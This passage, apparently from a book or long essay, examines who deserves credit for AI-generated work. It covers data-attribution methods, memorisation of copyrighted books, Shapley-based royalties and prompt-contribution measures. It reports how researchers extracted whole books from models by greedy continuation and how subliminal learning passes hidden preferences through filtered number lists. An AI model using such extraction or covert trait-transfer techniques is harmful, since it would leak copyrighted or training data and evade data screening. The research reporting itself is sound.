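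Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from documents the team had written, so a perfect attribution method would rank those documents first. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10 percent, and EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the team added documents that looked like the question but concerned something else, TRAK's success dropped almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names of the invented functions.

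The team traced much of the failure to averaging over whole documents, which dilutes the few words that contain the evidence for a fact. The usual loss adds to the problem because it multiplies the gradient for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the word. At a probability of 99 percent, the gradient keeps only a hundredth of its strength, so the facts the model has learned best barely affect the scores. Dropping that factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

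The team then removed documents from the training data and retrained the model, using a separate benchmark. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest cut the model's factual accuracy by 8 percent, compared with 40 percent when the ranking used the corrected loss. Standard TRAK had evidently missed most of the documents that affected accuracy. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using existing methods for copyright or for dividing credit.

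Matlin and colleagues recount a similar case. Researchers scored training documents by their estimated influence on a small language model's toxic output. Dropping the 10 percent with the highest scores reduced toxicity by 10 percent at most. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by a third and made the model clearly worse at ordinary text. The scores had mixed real abuse with common function words and odd words in harmless documents. When the researchers separated these and suppressed about 2 percent of the words during pre-training, toxicity fell four- to tenfold, so the influence came from passages rather than whole documents.

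### When the methods disagree

If two methods produced the same list for the heron, one might trust the list without knowing which method was better. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) suggests that this will rarely happen. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, with 1,000 training documents for each. The methods came from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, and shared words.

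One of their measures tests whether the scores from one method can predict which of two training documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was above 75 percent only for pairs of methods within the same family. Between families, the only pairs to exceed 65 percent matched a method based on shared words with one based on text similarity. Across complete rankings, gradient methods and text similarity had almost no correlation, and even methods within a family often agreed only moderately. The pattern barely changed from one model to another, so it probably isn't an accident of the set-up.

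Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because BM25 measures overlap in wording and a gradient method estimates the effect of training. But people will use the word "influence" for both. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim, even after other methods had gone against it. The designer's lawyer could commission a similarity search that ranks the 1956 poster near the top, and the company could commission a gradient method that ranks it in the millions. A list of influences should carry about as much weight as the method's record of matching the results of actual retraining, and nobody has such a record for a model trained on 2 billion pictures.

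### Memorised text

Tracing works much better when a model has memorised a training text and can reproduce it nearly word for word. A long enough match is not plausibly due to chance, so it can be traced without a theory of how training data influences outputs.

The most thorough measurements of how much of a book models memorize come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the team could compute exact probabilities. Starting at every tenth character of each book, the team gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product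 of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so a model that gives each correct token a 90 percent probability has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting all 50 right. The team counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

To test whether a model could pass this threshold by chance, the researchers used books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached even 10<sup>−13</sup> percent.

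Most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorised about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically all of *1984*, compared with less than 1 percent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. It had memorised about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while similar-sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 percent. Only half of the 200 books were a random sample. The team picked many of the others because they were famous or because their authors were suing, so the proportions don't describe books in general.

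The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue along the most probable path, feeding its own text back in. They added only chapter headings where the model tried to stop. The model produced the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original on a scale where 1 is identical. Commercial chatbots can do something similar. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted two of the fourteen books it tested, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost complete from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

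Copying is rarer with ordinary documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted three openly documented models with the beginnings of texts from their training data, and the models reproduced the next 50 tokens in about 1 to 2 percent of attempts. The rate was much higher for repeated text. For the model Comma, it was 0.9 percent for sequences that occurred once in the training data and 48.5 percent for those that occurred ten times or more, although only 26 prompts were in the second group. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates of how much training text language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 percent, and all are averages for particular models and methods.

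Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation than long ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) compares a model's completions of training text with its completions of similar text it had never seen. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B completed unseen ten-token passages about 24 percent as often as those from its training data. It can only have guessed the unseen passages, so a claim of memorisation needs this kind of comparison.

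Memorisation therefore gives firm evidence mainly about long passages and much-copied works. It can't show whether a designer's poster influenced the heron's palette if the model copied no part of the poster. Even an exact match identifies a text and not necessarily the person who supplied it, which matters in the lawsuits over memorised books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced passages in four places, all of them famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had very probably learned them from other copies on the internet.

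## Dividing credit among the people whose work trained the model

If researchers solved these measurement problems, the festival committee could find out exactly how the heron would have turned out without a given picture or group of pictures in the training data. But it might still be unable to name an author or divide a fee. A small example with two photographers and some code shows why.

### Two photographers and one heron

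Ana and Ben have each given the developer a set of heron photographs, and either set is enough to teach the model what a heron looks like. The developer's code and at least one of the sets together produce a poster worth $100. Any other combination produces nothing. Removing either set alone changes nothing, because the other is still there, but if both are removed, the model can't produce the poster.

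Leave-one-out, the definition of influence behind most tracing methods, pays each participant the amount the total would fall if only that participant were removed. The developer gets $100 and the photographers get nothing, the same as they would get for irrelevant pictures.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, also takes smaller groups into account. Participants join one at a time, each gets credit for what their arrival adds, and the credits are averaged over all possible orders. In two of the six orders here, the developer comes first, and the next photographer to arrive completes the poster and gets the $100. That photographer is Ana in one order and Ben in the other. In the remaining four orders, at least one photographer is already there when the developer arrives, so the developer gets the $100. The averages are $66.67 for the developer and $16.67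 for each photographer.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying copyright owners by Shapley value, partly because leave-one-out can give nothing to two owners of nearly identical work. They also point out that the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equal contributions earn equal shares, a participant who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two jobs together are the sum of the shares for each.

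The photographers get much less when there are more of them. With n interchangeable photographers, the developer completes the poster in every order except those that start with the developer, so the developer's share is n/(n + 1). The photographers split the remaining 1/(n + 1), which is 1/(n(n + 1)) each. If 10,000 people had sent in equally good photographs of herons, the developer would get $99.99 and the photographers would divide one cent.

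They could instead form a union that supplies all the photographs or none. The union and the developer are then the only two participants, and each is useless without the other, so the Shapley value gives them $50 each, however many members the union has. The developer could likewise raise its share by counting its thirty programmers separately, as long as the model could not run without each one's code.

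| Rule and participants | Developer's side | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley: developer, Ana, Ben | $66.67 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Shapley: developer, photographers' union | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Shapley: thirty programmers, Ana, Ben | $99.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Shapley: developer, Ana under two names, Ben | $75 | $16.67 | $8.33 |

Every row describes the same photographs, code and poster. Even with perfect measurements of every number the formula needs, someone would still have to decide who counts as a participant, and that decision changes the photographers' joint share from 20 cents to $50.

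The last row shows what happens if Ana registers copies of her photographs under a second name. With Ben as her only rival, she gains nothing, although she halves his share. With ten interchangeable photographers, her total would rise from $0.91 to $1.52. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that the Shapley value does not prevent this trick in games with diminishing returns, where a participant adds no more to a large group than to a smaller one within it. Dividing a fixed pot among the photographers alone is such a game. Ana and Ben would each get $50 of a $100 pot, but Ana would get $66.67 if she registered twice.

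The same thing happened with real data in an experiment from *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), in which two parties pooled pictures of digits to train a classifier. The first held 0s and 8s, and the second held 2s and 8s. As the second party entered more copies of its pictures, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell.

Other rules resist copying but have drawbacks. The Banzhaf value averages what a participant adds to every possible group, counting each group equally. Under this rule, Ana's two entries would earn $25 each, the same $50 total she got before copying, but Ben's payment would fall from $50 to $25. That leaves $25 of the pot unspent, and if the developer scales the payments up to use all of it, Ana gets two thirds again.

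### Naming sources without dividing the credit

Scholars can cite a paper without saying what percentage of their argument came from it. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar yes-or-no standard for software, called counterfactual credit attribution. It requires a system to credit any input on which its output significantly depends. Someone who doesn't credit an earlier work should have been able to produce the new one without knowing about it. The paper quotes the US Supreme Court's example of two poets who write the same poem without knowing of each other; both poems count as original.

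The formal version concerns a system that takes in a set of inputs S and produces an output along with a list of the inputs it credits. For every input i, the system must either always credit i or satisfy

M(S, given that i is uncredited) ≈ M(S without i).

M gives the probability of each possible result, which includes both the output and the list of credits. The sign ≈ means that no set of results is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely on one side as on the other, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the probabilities can differ by at most about 10 percent. So when the system leaves someone out of the credits, its results must be almost as likely as they would be if it had never received that person's work.

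A system can meet the standard by crediting everybody, so the useful question is how short the list can be. Livni and colleagues studied programs that learn to sort things into two classes. They proved that any family of sorting rules that can be learned from examples can also be learned under the strictest version of the standard, with ε and δ both zero, while crediting very few examples. The bound on the number of credits grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from a million examples to a billion raises it by half.

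The standard guarantees that Ana or Ben gets credit, but which of them does can depend on something as arbitrary as whose file the system read first. A system that credits neither photographer violates the standard. Without Ana's photographs, it would have only Ben's and would have to credit him, so removing Ana, who was uncredited, would change the list. But a system that always credits Ben and never Ana meets the standard, because removing her photographs would change neither the poster nor the list. A system that always credits Ana also meets it.

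Chatbots pose a harder problem because they write one token at a time. The obvious way to make one credit its sources is to have it credit sources for each token and then combine the lists. In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) prove that a model built this way can meet the standard perfectly at every token and still violate it by an arbitrarily large amount over the whole text.

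Their counterexample uses one document and two possible tokens, a and b. With or without the document, the model first writes a with probability 1 percent and b with probability 99 percent. After a, a model without the document always writes b, while a model with the document is equally likely to write b without credit or a second a that credits the document. After b, the model always writes a, and it credits the document if it has it. Each step meets the standard. But the only uncredited text the model with the document can produce is "ab", so "ab" has a probability of 100 percent among its uncredited texts, while a model without the document writes "ab" 1 percent of the time.

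Cohen and Zhang also considered adding credits to a finished model, without changing what it writes, through a program that can only query the model. They proved that, with δ = 0, such a program cannot in general keep its credits close to the necessary minimum unless it makes a number of queries that roughly doubles with each additional token. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a program that works well on ordinary models or one that can look inside them.

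The proof made Cohen and Zhang doubt the definition. In some of their models the document makes practically no difference to the text, yet the standard still requires the model to credit it a fixed fraction of the time. They suggest that allowing δ to be greater than zero might fix this.

Neither version of the standard would yet help the people behind the festival poster. Livni and colleagues' version applies to training and gives one list of credits for the whole model, so a picture of a heron and a picture of a teapot would have identical credits. Cohen and Zhang's version covers documents that a model consults while writing, such as pages from a database. Crediting particular training pictures for a particular heron would require applying the standard to training and generation together, which they leave for future work.

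### A preference in a list of numbers

Even a complete and correct list of sources might not show where a model's taste came from. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from examples that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removed any reply that contained anything but numbers. They trained a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and then asked it for its favourite animal.

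*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 replies from each teacher model. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat 8 percent of the time. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so 42 percent of the time, and students of a teacher instructed to hate cats did so 39 percent of the time. For cats, then, the students picked up mainly the subject and not the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude mattered a good deal for the colour crimson, which 65 percent of answers named as a favourite when the teacher loved it and 3 percent when the teacher hated it.

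Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud's team had other language models look for the hidden preference in the numbers, and none could identify it. Hadley and Gultepe suspected that the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model, which the student shares because it is a copy of the teacher. To test this, they added random noise to the model's parameters before making the teacher and the student from it. Noise ought to blur any meaningful link between cats and numbers, such as extra nines because cats are said to have nine lives, but the effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. They don't claim this proves that accidental connections are the whole explanation.

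These experiments are evidence that a model can acquire a taste from examples that do not visibly express it. The student's liking for cats obviously comes from the person who wrote the instruction to love cats, but that instruction appears nowhere in the student's training data. A search by similarity would find nothing about cats, and even a perfect measurement of influence would return lists of numbers. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the preference depends on particular tokens, the ones where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that hiding these during training eliminates the effect. The tokens can therefore be identified, but nobody reading them would recognise a taste for cats.

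Amjith and colleagues also tested whether such a preference affects generated pictures. Some image models use a language model to read the prompt, so the team replaced that language model with a student and left the rest unchanged. With the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a student with a preference for cats raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. Students trained on colours or art styles raised the share of their trait by less than one point, although the language model's internal representation of images had shifted towards those traits. If this holds for other image models, hidden preferences could affect whether the festival gets a heron, but they probably wouldn't be the source of its 1950s palette.

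The effect is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a model named a wolf 8.9 percent of the time before training and up to 50.4 percent afterwards, but only when the questions came with the same background instruction as in training. With no instruction, the rate was 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead.

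They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can cross between different base models, though usually very weakly. Cloud's team had concluded that the teacher and student must share the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo used much smaller models and also got the effect when training all the parameters. With number lists, 97 percent of students with the same base as their teacher named the target animal more readily than any comparison student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and saw their training data in a different order, only 19 percent of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

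Sharing a base with the teacher mattered much less when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that it gave no consistent advantage in that case. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so a preference could pass between unrelated models more easily than the experiments with numbers suggest.

### Paying contributors anyway

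Some proposals pay contributors by estimated influence and accept the problems. The most detailed is the Shapley royalty share of Wang, Deng and colleagues. For a generated picture x, it scores any group S of copyright owners by

v(S) = log p<sub>S</sub>(x),

where p<sub>S</sub>(x) is the probability that a model trained on the data of only those owners would produce x. A Shapley calculation turns the scores into values for the owners, sets negative values to zero, and divides the royalty in proportion to the rest.

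The team tried this on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, treating each painter as a copyright owner. The largest share went to the painter whose style the generated picture most resembled. Four owners form 16 possible groups, including the empty group, and each group needs its own trained model. Twenty owners would require more than a million models. The team therefore recommends the scheme for a few large owners and suggests estimating the shares from a sample of sales.

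In a similar test with logos, Wang, Deng and colleagues treated Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google as the owners and asked for logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four had supplied. The shares were nearly equal, which they count as a success because no owner got a disproportionate share. But the formula always divides the whole royalty among the owners, so each would get about a quarter of the money for a logo with no direct connection to its data.

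They also suggest including the developer as a participant that every group needs, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Under that formula, the developer gets exactly half if each owner's data adds a separate amount to the score, and nearly everything if the owners are interchangeable. So a developer would keep more of the money by training on many similar stock photographs than by training on unique archives.

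In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated training by estimating, at each training step, how much each example reduces the model's error on a chosen target text. They then add up the estimates over the run. A more exact version also accounts for interactions between examples, so near-copies share the value. The simpler version takes barely longer than ordinary training, and the more exact one about twice as long.

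The team tested the method on a small GPT-2 model, using rewritten versions of training texts as targets. When a target shared only a similar topic with the original, the method ranked the original about 142nd on average among some 320,000 training texts. A search for shared words ranked it about 20,900th. In one example, the original was a Wikipedia article about a musician recruiting a new band, and the target was a story about a classical violinist exploring jazz. The researchers conclude that owners deserve payment even when the output does not resemble their work.

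The method measures influence but does not set a price. About 16 percent of the training texts had negative values, meaning they made the model worse at the target texts, and it is unclear what their owners would be owed. The method also needs the target before training starts, when nobody had yet asked for the heron. The researchers suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to estimate the values later.

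Wang, Deng and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma to share the revenue of AI music platforms according to influence scores from TRAK, one of the gradient methods. But TRAK misses most of the sources when many documents teach the same fact, and it would probably also miss many of the musicians who work in a popular genre.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that creators, users, publishers and AI companies negotiate the purpose of attribution for each kind of use and then choose a test. The framework starts from what each party wants. A novelist may want money, while an academic may let a model use their papers for free in return for citations. The test could be how similar the output is to an existing work, how much the work is estimated to have influenced the model, or whether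 the developer used the work at all.

They illustrate this with an imagined writing assistant. Under a flat rule, every writer whose work is in the training data would get a negotiated share of a licence fee. If the assistant suggested something very close to a rare element in a writer's work, such as an unusual plot, that writer would also get a tiny payment, or a somewhat larger one if the user kept the suggestion. These extra payments would depend on similarity, not on estimated influence.

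A deal in Denmark already works partly this way. An organisation representing 99 percent of the Danish news industry has licensed articles to ProRata, a company whose software answers questions by looking up news articles. According to Wührl and colleagues, ProRata promises on its website to share a fixed 50 percent of its revenue with its content partners, though the financial terms of the Danish deal are not public. The deal is with the publishers and may not reflect the interests of individual journalists.

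Wührl and colleagues would also have developers pay for material that passes through another model first. Otherwise a developer could train one model on people's work, have it write new examples, and train the next model on those without owing anyone anything. The test of whether a developer used the work at any stage covers this case, and would also cover a preference that a model picked up from a list of numbers.

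When several works match an output equally well, they suggest listing the oldest first, so that nobody gains by making copies, and ordering works of the same age at random. Ana would come before Ben if she had published her herons first. If both had published on the same day, the software would pick the order at random.

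## What the user decides by prompting and choosing

The user, not the people who supplied pictures or ratings for the model, asked for a heron with a double bass on the festival poster. The user may then have looked through a hundred pictures and kept one. Prompting and choosing determine different things about a picture, and we can roughly estimate how much each determines.

### Measuring what a prompt contributes

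The main proposal for measuring a prompt comes from information theory, which treats information as surprise. If a model would write a text with probability p, the text carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a text that is half as likely carries one bit more. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, compare two such figures for the same output y. I(y) is its information when the model has no prompt, and I(y | x) is what remains when the model has the user's input x. The human contribution is

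φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y).

Suppose a model would write a certain poem with probability 2<sup>−100</sup> unprompted and 2<sup>−40</sup> after reading the user's notes. The notes account for 60 of the poem's 100 bits, so φ is 60 percent.

The team tested the formula on 2,000 each of scientific abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Language models wrote new versions from less and less material: the whole text, a summary, a title and, except for poems, only a subject. The score fell at each step. Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of outputs and agreed with the score about which had more human input in 96 percent of cases. But the team had excluded pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, so the annotators judged few close cases. Among real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 93 percent and one for creative writing scored 16 percent.

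The score measures how predictable the prompt makes the wording, which has little to do with how good the prompt is. "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark" contains an idea, but it would score low because it leaves nearly all of the wording open. A long prompt scores zero if the model ignores it, since I(y | x) then equals I(y). That is fair because the score measures influence, not effort. Models do ignore prompts. According to *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the image service Midjourney answers some prompts with variations on the same few motifs, apparently because it doesn't recognise the words.

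The score is also easy to cheat. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, asked language models to write news articles from a headline and to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. With Llama 3.1 8B, the codes raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.75, above the score for articles written from a summary of the key ideas. A random code is almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it scores close to the maximum. The score is an average weighted by surprise, so a few codes can raise it substantially. In one example, the body of an article accounts for 80 percent of the surprise and scores 0.40, while the codes account for 20 percent and score 0.95. The whole article then scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

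The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as the prompt. The same articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the evaluator was given the codes in the prompt and 0.15 when it was given only the rest of the request. Even a complete record doesn't show who wrote the prompt, since a user can paste in one that another model produced. If a prompt appears to show a contribution of c, the user's actual contribution may be c or zero, so any estimate made from the record alone will be off by at least c/2 in one of the two cases. Amin and colleagues would ask for evidence of the process, such as drafts and revision histories.

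A newer method scores the ideas in a text, not its wording. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) start with a finished text and the task behind it, such as an article and its headline. They have a model list the facts in the text, delete them one by one, and rewrite the article from the facts that remain. They stop when the rewritten article is no more surprising than one the model would write from the headline alone. The score is the share of facts deleted. The median score was 0.7 for 100 newspaper articles written by people and 0.0 for generated ones.

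Sharma and colleagues worry about a case in which a reviewer finds four flaws in a scientific paper, notes them in a sentence, and has a model write the full review. Most of the words are the model's, but the method would credit the reviewer with finding the flaws, which is what the journal needed. But the method gives more credit for facts the model does not know than for good thinking. School essays scored lower than news articles, probably because students seldom use obscure facts. Text by a different language model also scored above zero, although no person had contributed to it.

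Most people write more than one prompt. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 real conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on code, data, writing or plans. The chatbot did 11 to 26 percent of the work of shaping the goals, depending on the kind of task. Its share was larger for small, concrete requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary for Manhattan. In data analysis, chatbots eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Ten people who saw such an analysis of their own conversations changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale, so users' own accounts of how much they decided may be unreliable.

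### What the prompt leaves open in a picture

Xie and colleagues tested only text. In *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024) use the image model itself to estimate how much information a prompt and a picture share. At each stage of removing noise, they run the network with and without the prompt and measure the difference between its two noise estimates. A larger difference means the prompt is guiding the picture more. They used this to find pictures that match their prompts well, but nobody seems to have used it to divide credit.

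Current models follow ordinary descriptions closely. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested models on the 48 hardest of about 7,000 written descriptions of photographs. These descriptions specified exact counts, lettering and positions. One AI model wrote a checklist for each picture and another applied it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while two other systems scored about 65. The two leaders lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes.

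Image models still often fail on harder instructions. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 prompts at the limit of what models can do, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points to the setting sun. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro (another name for Gemini 3 Pro Image), met every requirement on 23.9 percent of them. More explicit wording doesn't necessarily help much. In *LogicVal* (2026), which tests whether pictures obey a logical rule and contain the right number of objects, it raised GPT-Image-2's success rate on one class of rules only from 58 to 61 percent.

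Software can help much more. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite each prompt, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. The gain was largest on prompts that require a calculation, presumably because the language model worked out the answer and put it in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 percent by writing a program to draw the picture, though the results were less attractive. In both cases the picture matches the user's request more closely because a second model has made some of the decisions.

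Even a model that followed the prompt exactly would have to fill in what the prompt leaves out, and much of that depends on the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) found that changing the seed altered the model's internal version of the picture about four times as much as changing one style word in the prompt. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tried five seeds on more than a thousand prompts and found that the seed matters much less to whether the things the user asked for appear at all. So a user who asks for a heron decides that the picture has one, but much of where it stands depends on the seed. Even fixing both the prompt and the seed doesn't fully fix the picture. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), processing several pictures at once changed nearly every output from six image models.

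Longer prompts leave less to chance, even in details the user didn't specify. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, gave four models prompts of 250 to 450 words and generated pictures with different seeds. The pictures were more alike than those from shortened prompts, and they also resembled one another in things the prompt never mentioned, such as hairstyle and background. An information measure would count this narrowing as the user's contribution, although it is closer to a side effect, since the user didn't choose those details.

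### How much a choice can add

A user who picks one picture from N adds at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. If the model produces a picture x with probability p(x), the chance that x appears among N pictures is at most N × p(x), so choosing can make x at most N times as likely. Choosing one of four pictures adds at most 2 bits, and choosing one of a hundred adds at most 6.6. Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture the US Copyright Office refused to register, said he had entered at least 624 prompts. If each gave four pictures, he chose from 2,496, which adds at most 11.3 bits.

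An obvious choice adds less information than the maximum. If one of the four herons has three legs and two others have no beak, almost everyone will pick the fourth, so the choice reveals very little about the person who made it. If nine people in ten would pick the same picture and the rest would divide evenly among the other three, the choice carries about 0.6 bits on average.

An image can hold far more information than this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that stores a 512 × 512 pixel image as 1,024 codes, each from a list of 131,072. Each code takes 17 bits, so the image takes up to 17,408. Allen's 11.3 bits would be less than 0.1 percent of that maximum. If each of the fourteen words in the heron prompt were a free choice from a list of 16,384 words, the prompt would come to 196 bits, or about 1 percent.

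These percentages understate the user's contribution, because many of the 17,408 bits encode small details such as the grain of the paper and the exact edge of a cloud. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) mentions a method that represents an image with only 32 codes. If each came from a list of 4,096, the picture would take 384 bits, and 11.3 bits would be 3 percent of it. Bits also differ in importance; a jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty is a single bit. The arithmetic does show that most of what is in a generated picture came from somewhere other than the user's choice, however important that choice was.

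### Photographs, found objects and shells

People have long given credit for choosing. A photographer may shoot several rolls of film and print one frame. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition under the name R. Mutt, and a magazine defended it by arguing that it didn't matter whether Mutt had made it, because "He CHOSE it." Curators build reputations on exhibitions of other people's work.

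The blogger Andy Masley compares making an AI picture to finding a neat rock. The finder isn't responsible for the rock's shape, but might deserve a little credit for knowing where to look, and can arrange it with other rocks to show a particular taste. Making a playlist is similar. When Masley published a large collection of AI pictures, several readers wrote to say that their tastes were closer to his than they had expected. A collection can show taste when a single picture usually can't, partly because the information from each choice adds up. Thirty pictures, each chosen from a hundred, carry up to 199 bits about the person who chose them.

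Choosing well can also take skill. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional artists and laypeople prompted an image model and picked from the four pictures it produced each time. The artists got better results. Everyone used the same four seeds, so the same prompt always gave the same pictures and no one had luckier seeds than anyone else. But the participants both wrote the prompts and made the choices, so the artists' advantage may have come mostly from their prompts.

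One argument against treating selection as creation compares it to collecting shells. Someone who looks at 2,496 shells on a beach and takes home the loveliest has shown taste and patience, but did not make its spiral. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related point about natural selection in 1984. If a school admits only children who read at a certain level to a class, the rule explains why everyone in the class reads that well, but not why any particular child does. In the same way, the user's choice explains why a long-necked heron is on the town's walls, but not why that heron has a long neck.

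The familiar examples answer this objection less well than they first seem to. Duchamp's admirers praise him for submitting a urinal to an art exhibition, not for the curve of the porcelain. A photographer produces the frames by choosing where to stand and when to press the shutter. When the American photographer Garry Winogrand died in 1984, he left about 2,500 rolls of undeveloped film. Other people picked the frames to exhibit, but the photographs are still Winogrand's, so picking the frame is not what makes someone the author of a photograph. Someone who chooses a work can deserve credit for the choice, and for a collection as a whole, without deserving credit for the work's details.

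Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether the person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, not on the final choice or the number of prompts. Those reasons needn't exist at the start, since an unexpected picture may show people what they wanted. But people must be able to reject what the system offers and so change what comes next. One of Cao's tests is to ask what output one would reject even if it were visually impressive. A user who pressed the button 624 times and kept the most striking result might have no answer, while another with the same 624 prompts might have rejected hundreds of striking pictures because the heron looked too solemn for a jazz festival.

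### When each choice builds on the last

Sober's argument works best for a single choice from a finished set. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that repeated selection is different, because whatever survives one round affects what can turn up in the next. Newer image tools work in rounds. Suppose the user picks the longest-necked of four herons, asks for four variations on it, picks the longest neck again, and continues until they have made twenty choices. Each choice adds at most 2 bits of information, for a total of at most 40. To get that much from a single choice, the user would have to look through 2<sup>40</sup> pictures, about a trillion. The final neck may be longer than any the original prompt was likely to produce, and the user's choices are a large part of the reason.

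Editing by conversation lets the user say what is wrong with an image instead of regenerating it and hoping for a better one. For example, a user who has generated a picture of a heron can ask for a longer neck and nothing else. If the tool changes only the neck, the details the user has already accepted stay in place and the user's decisions accumulate. But if it also redraws the sky, the user has to check the whole image again.

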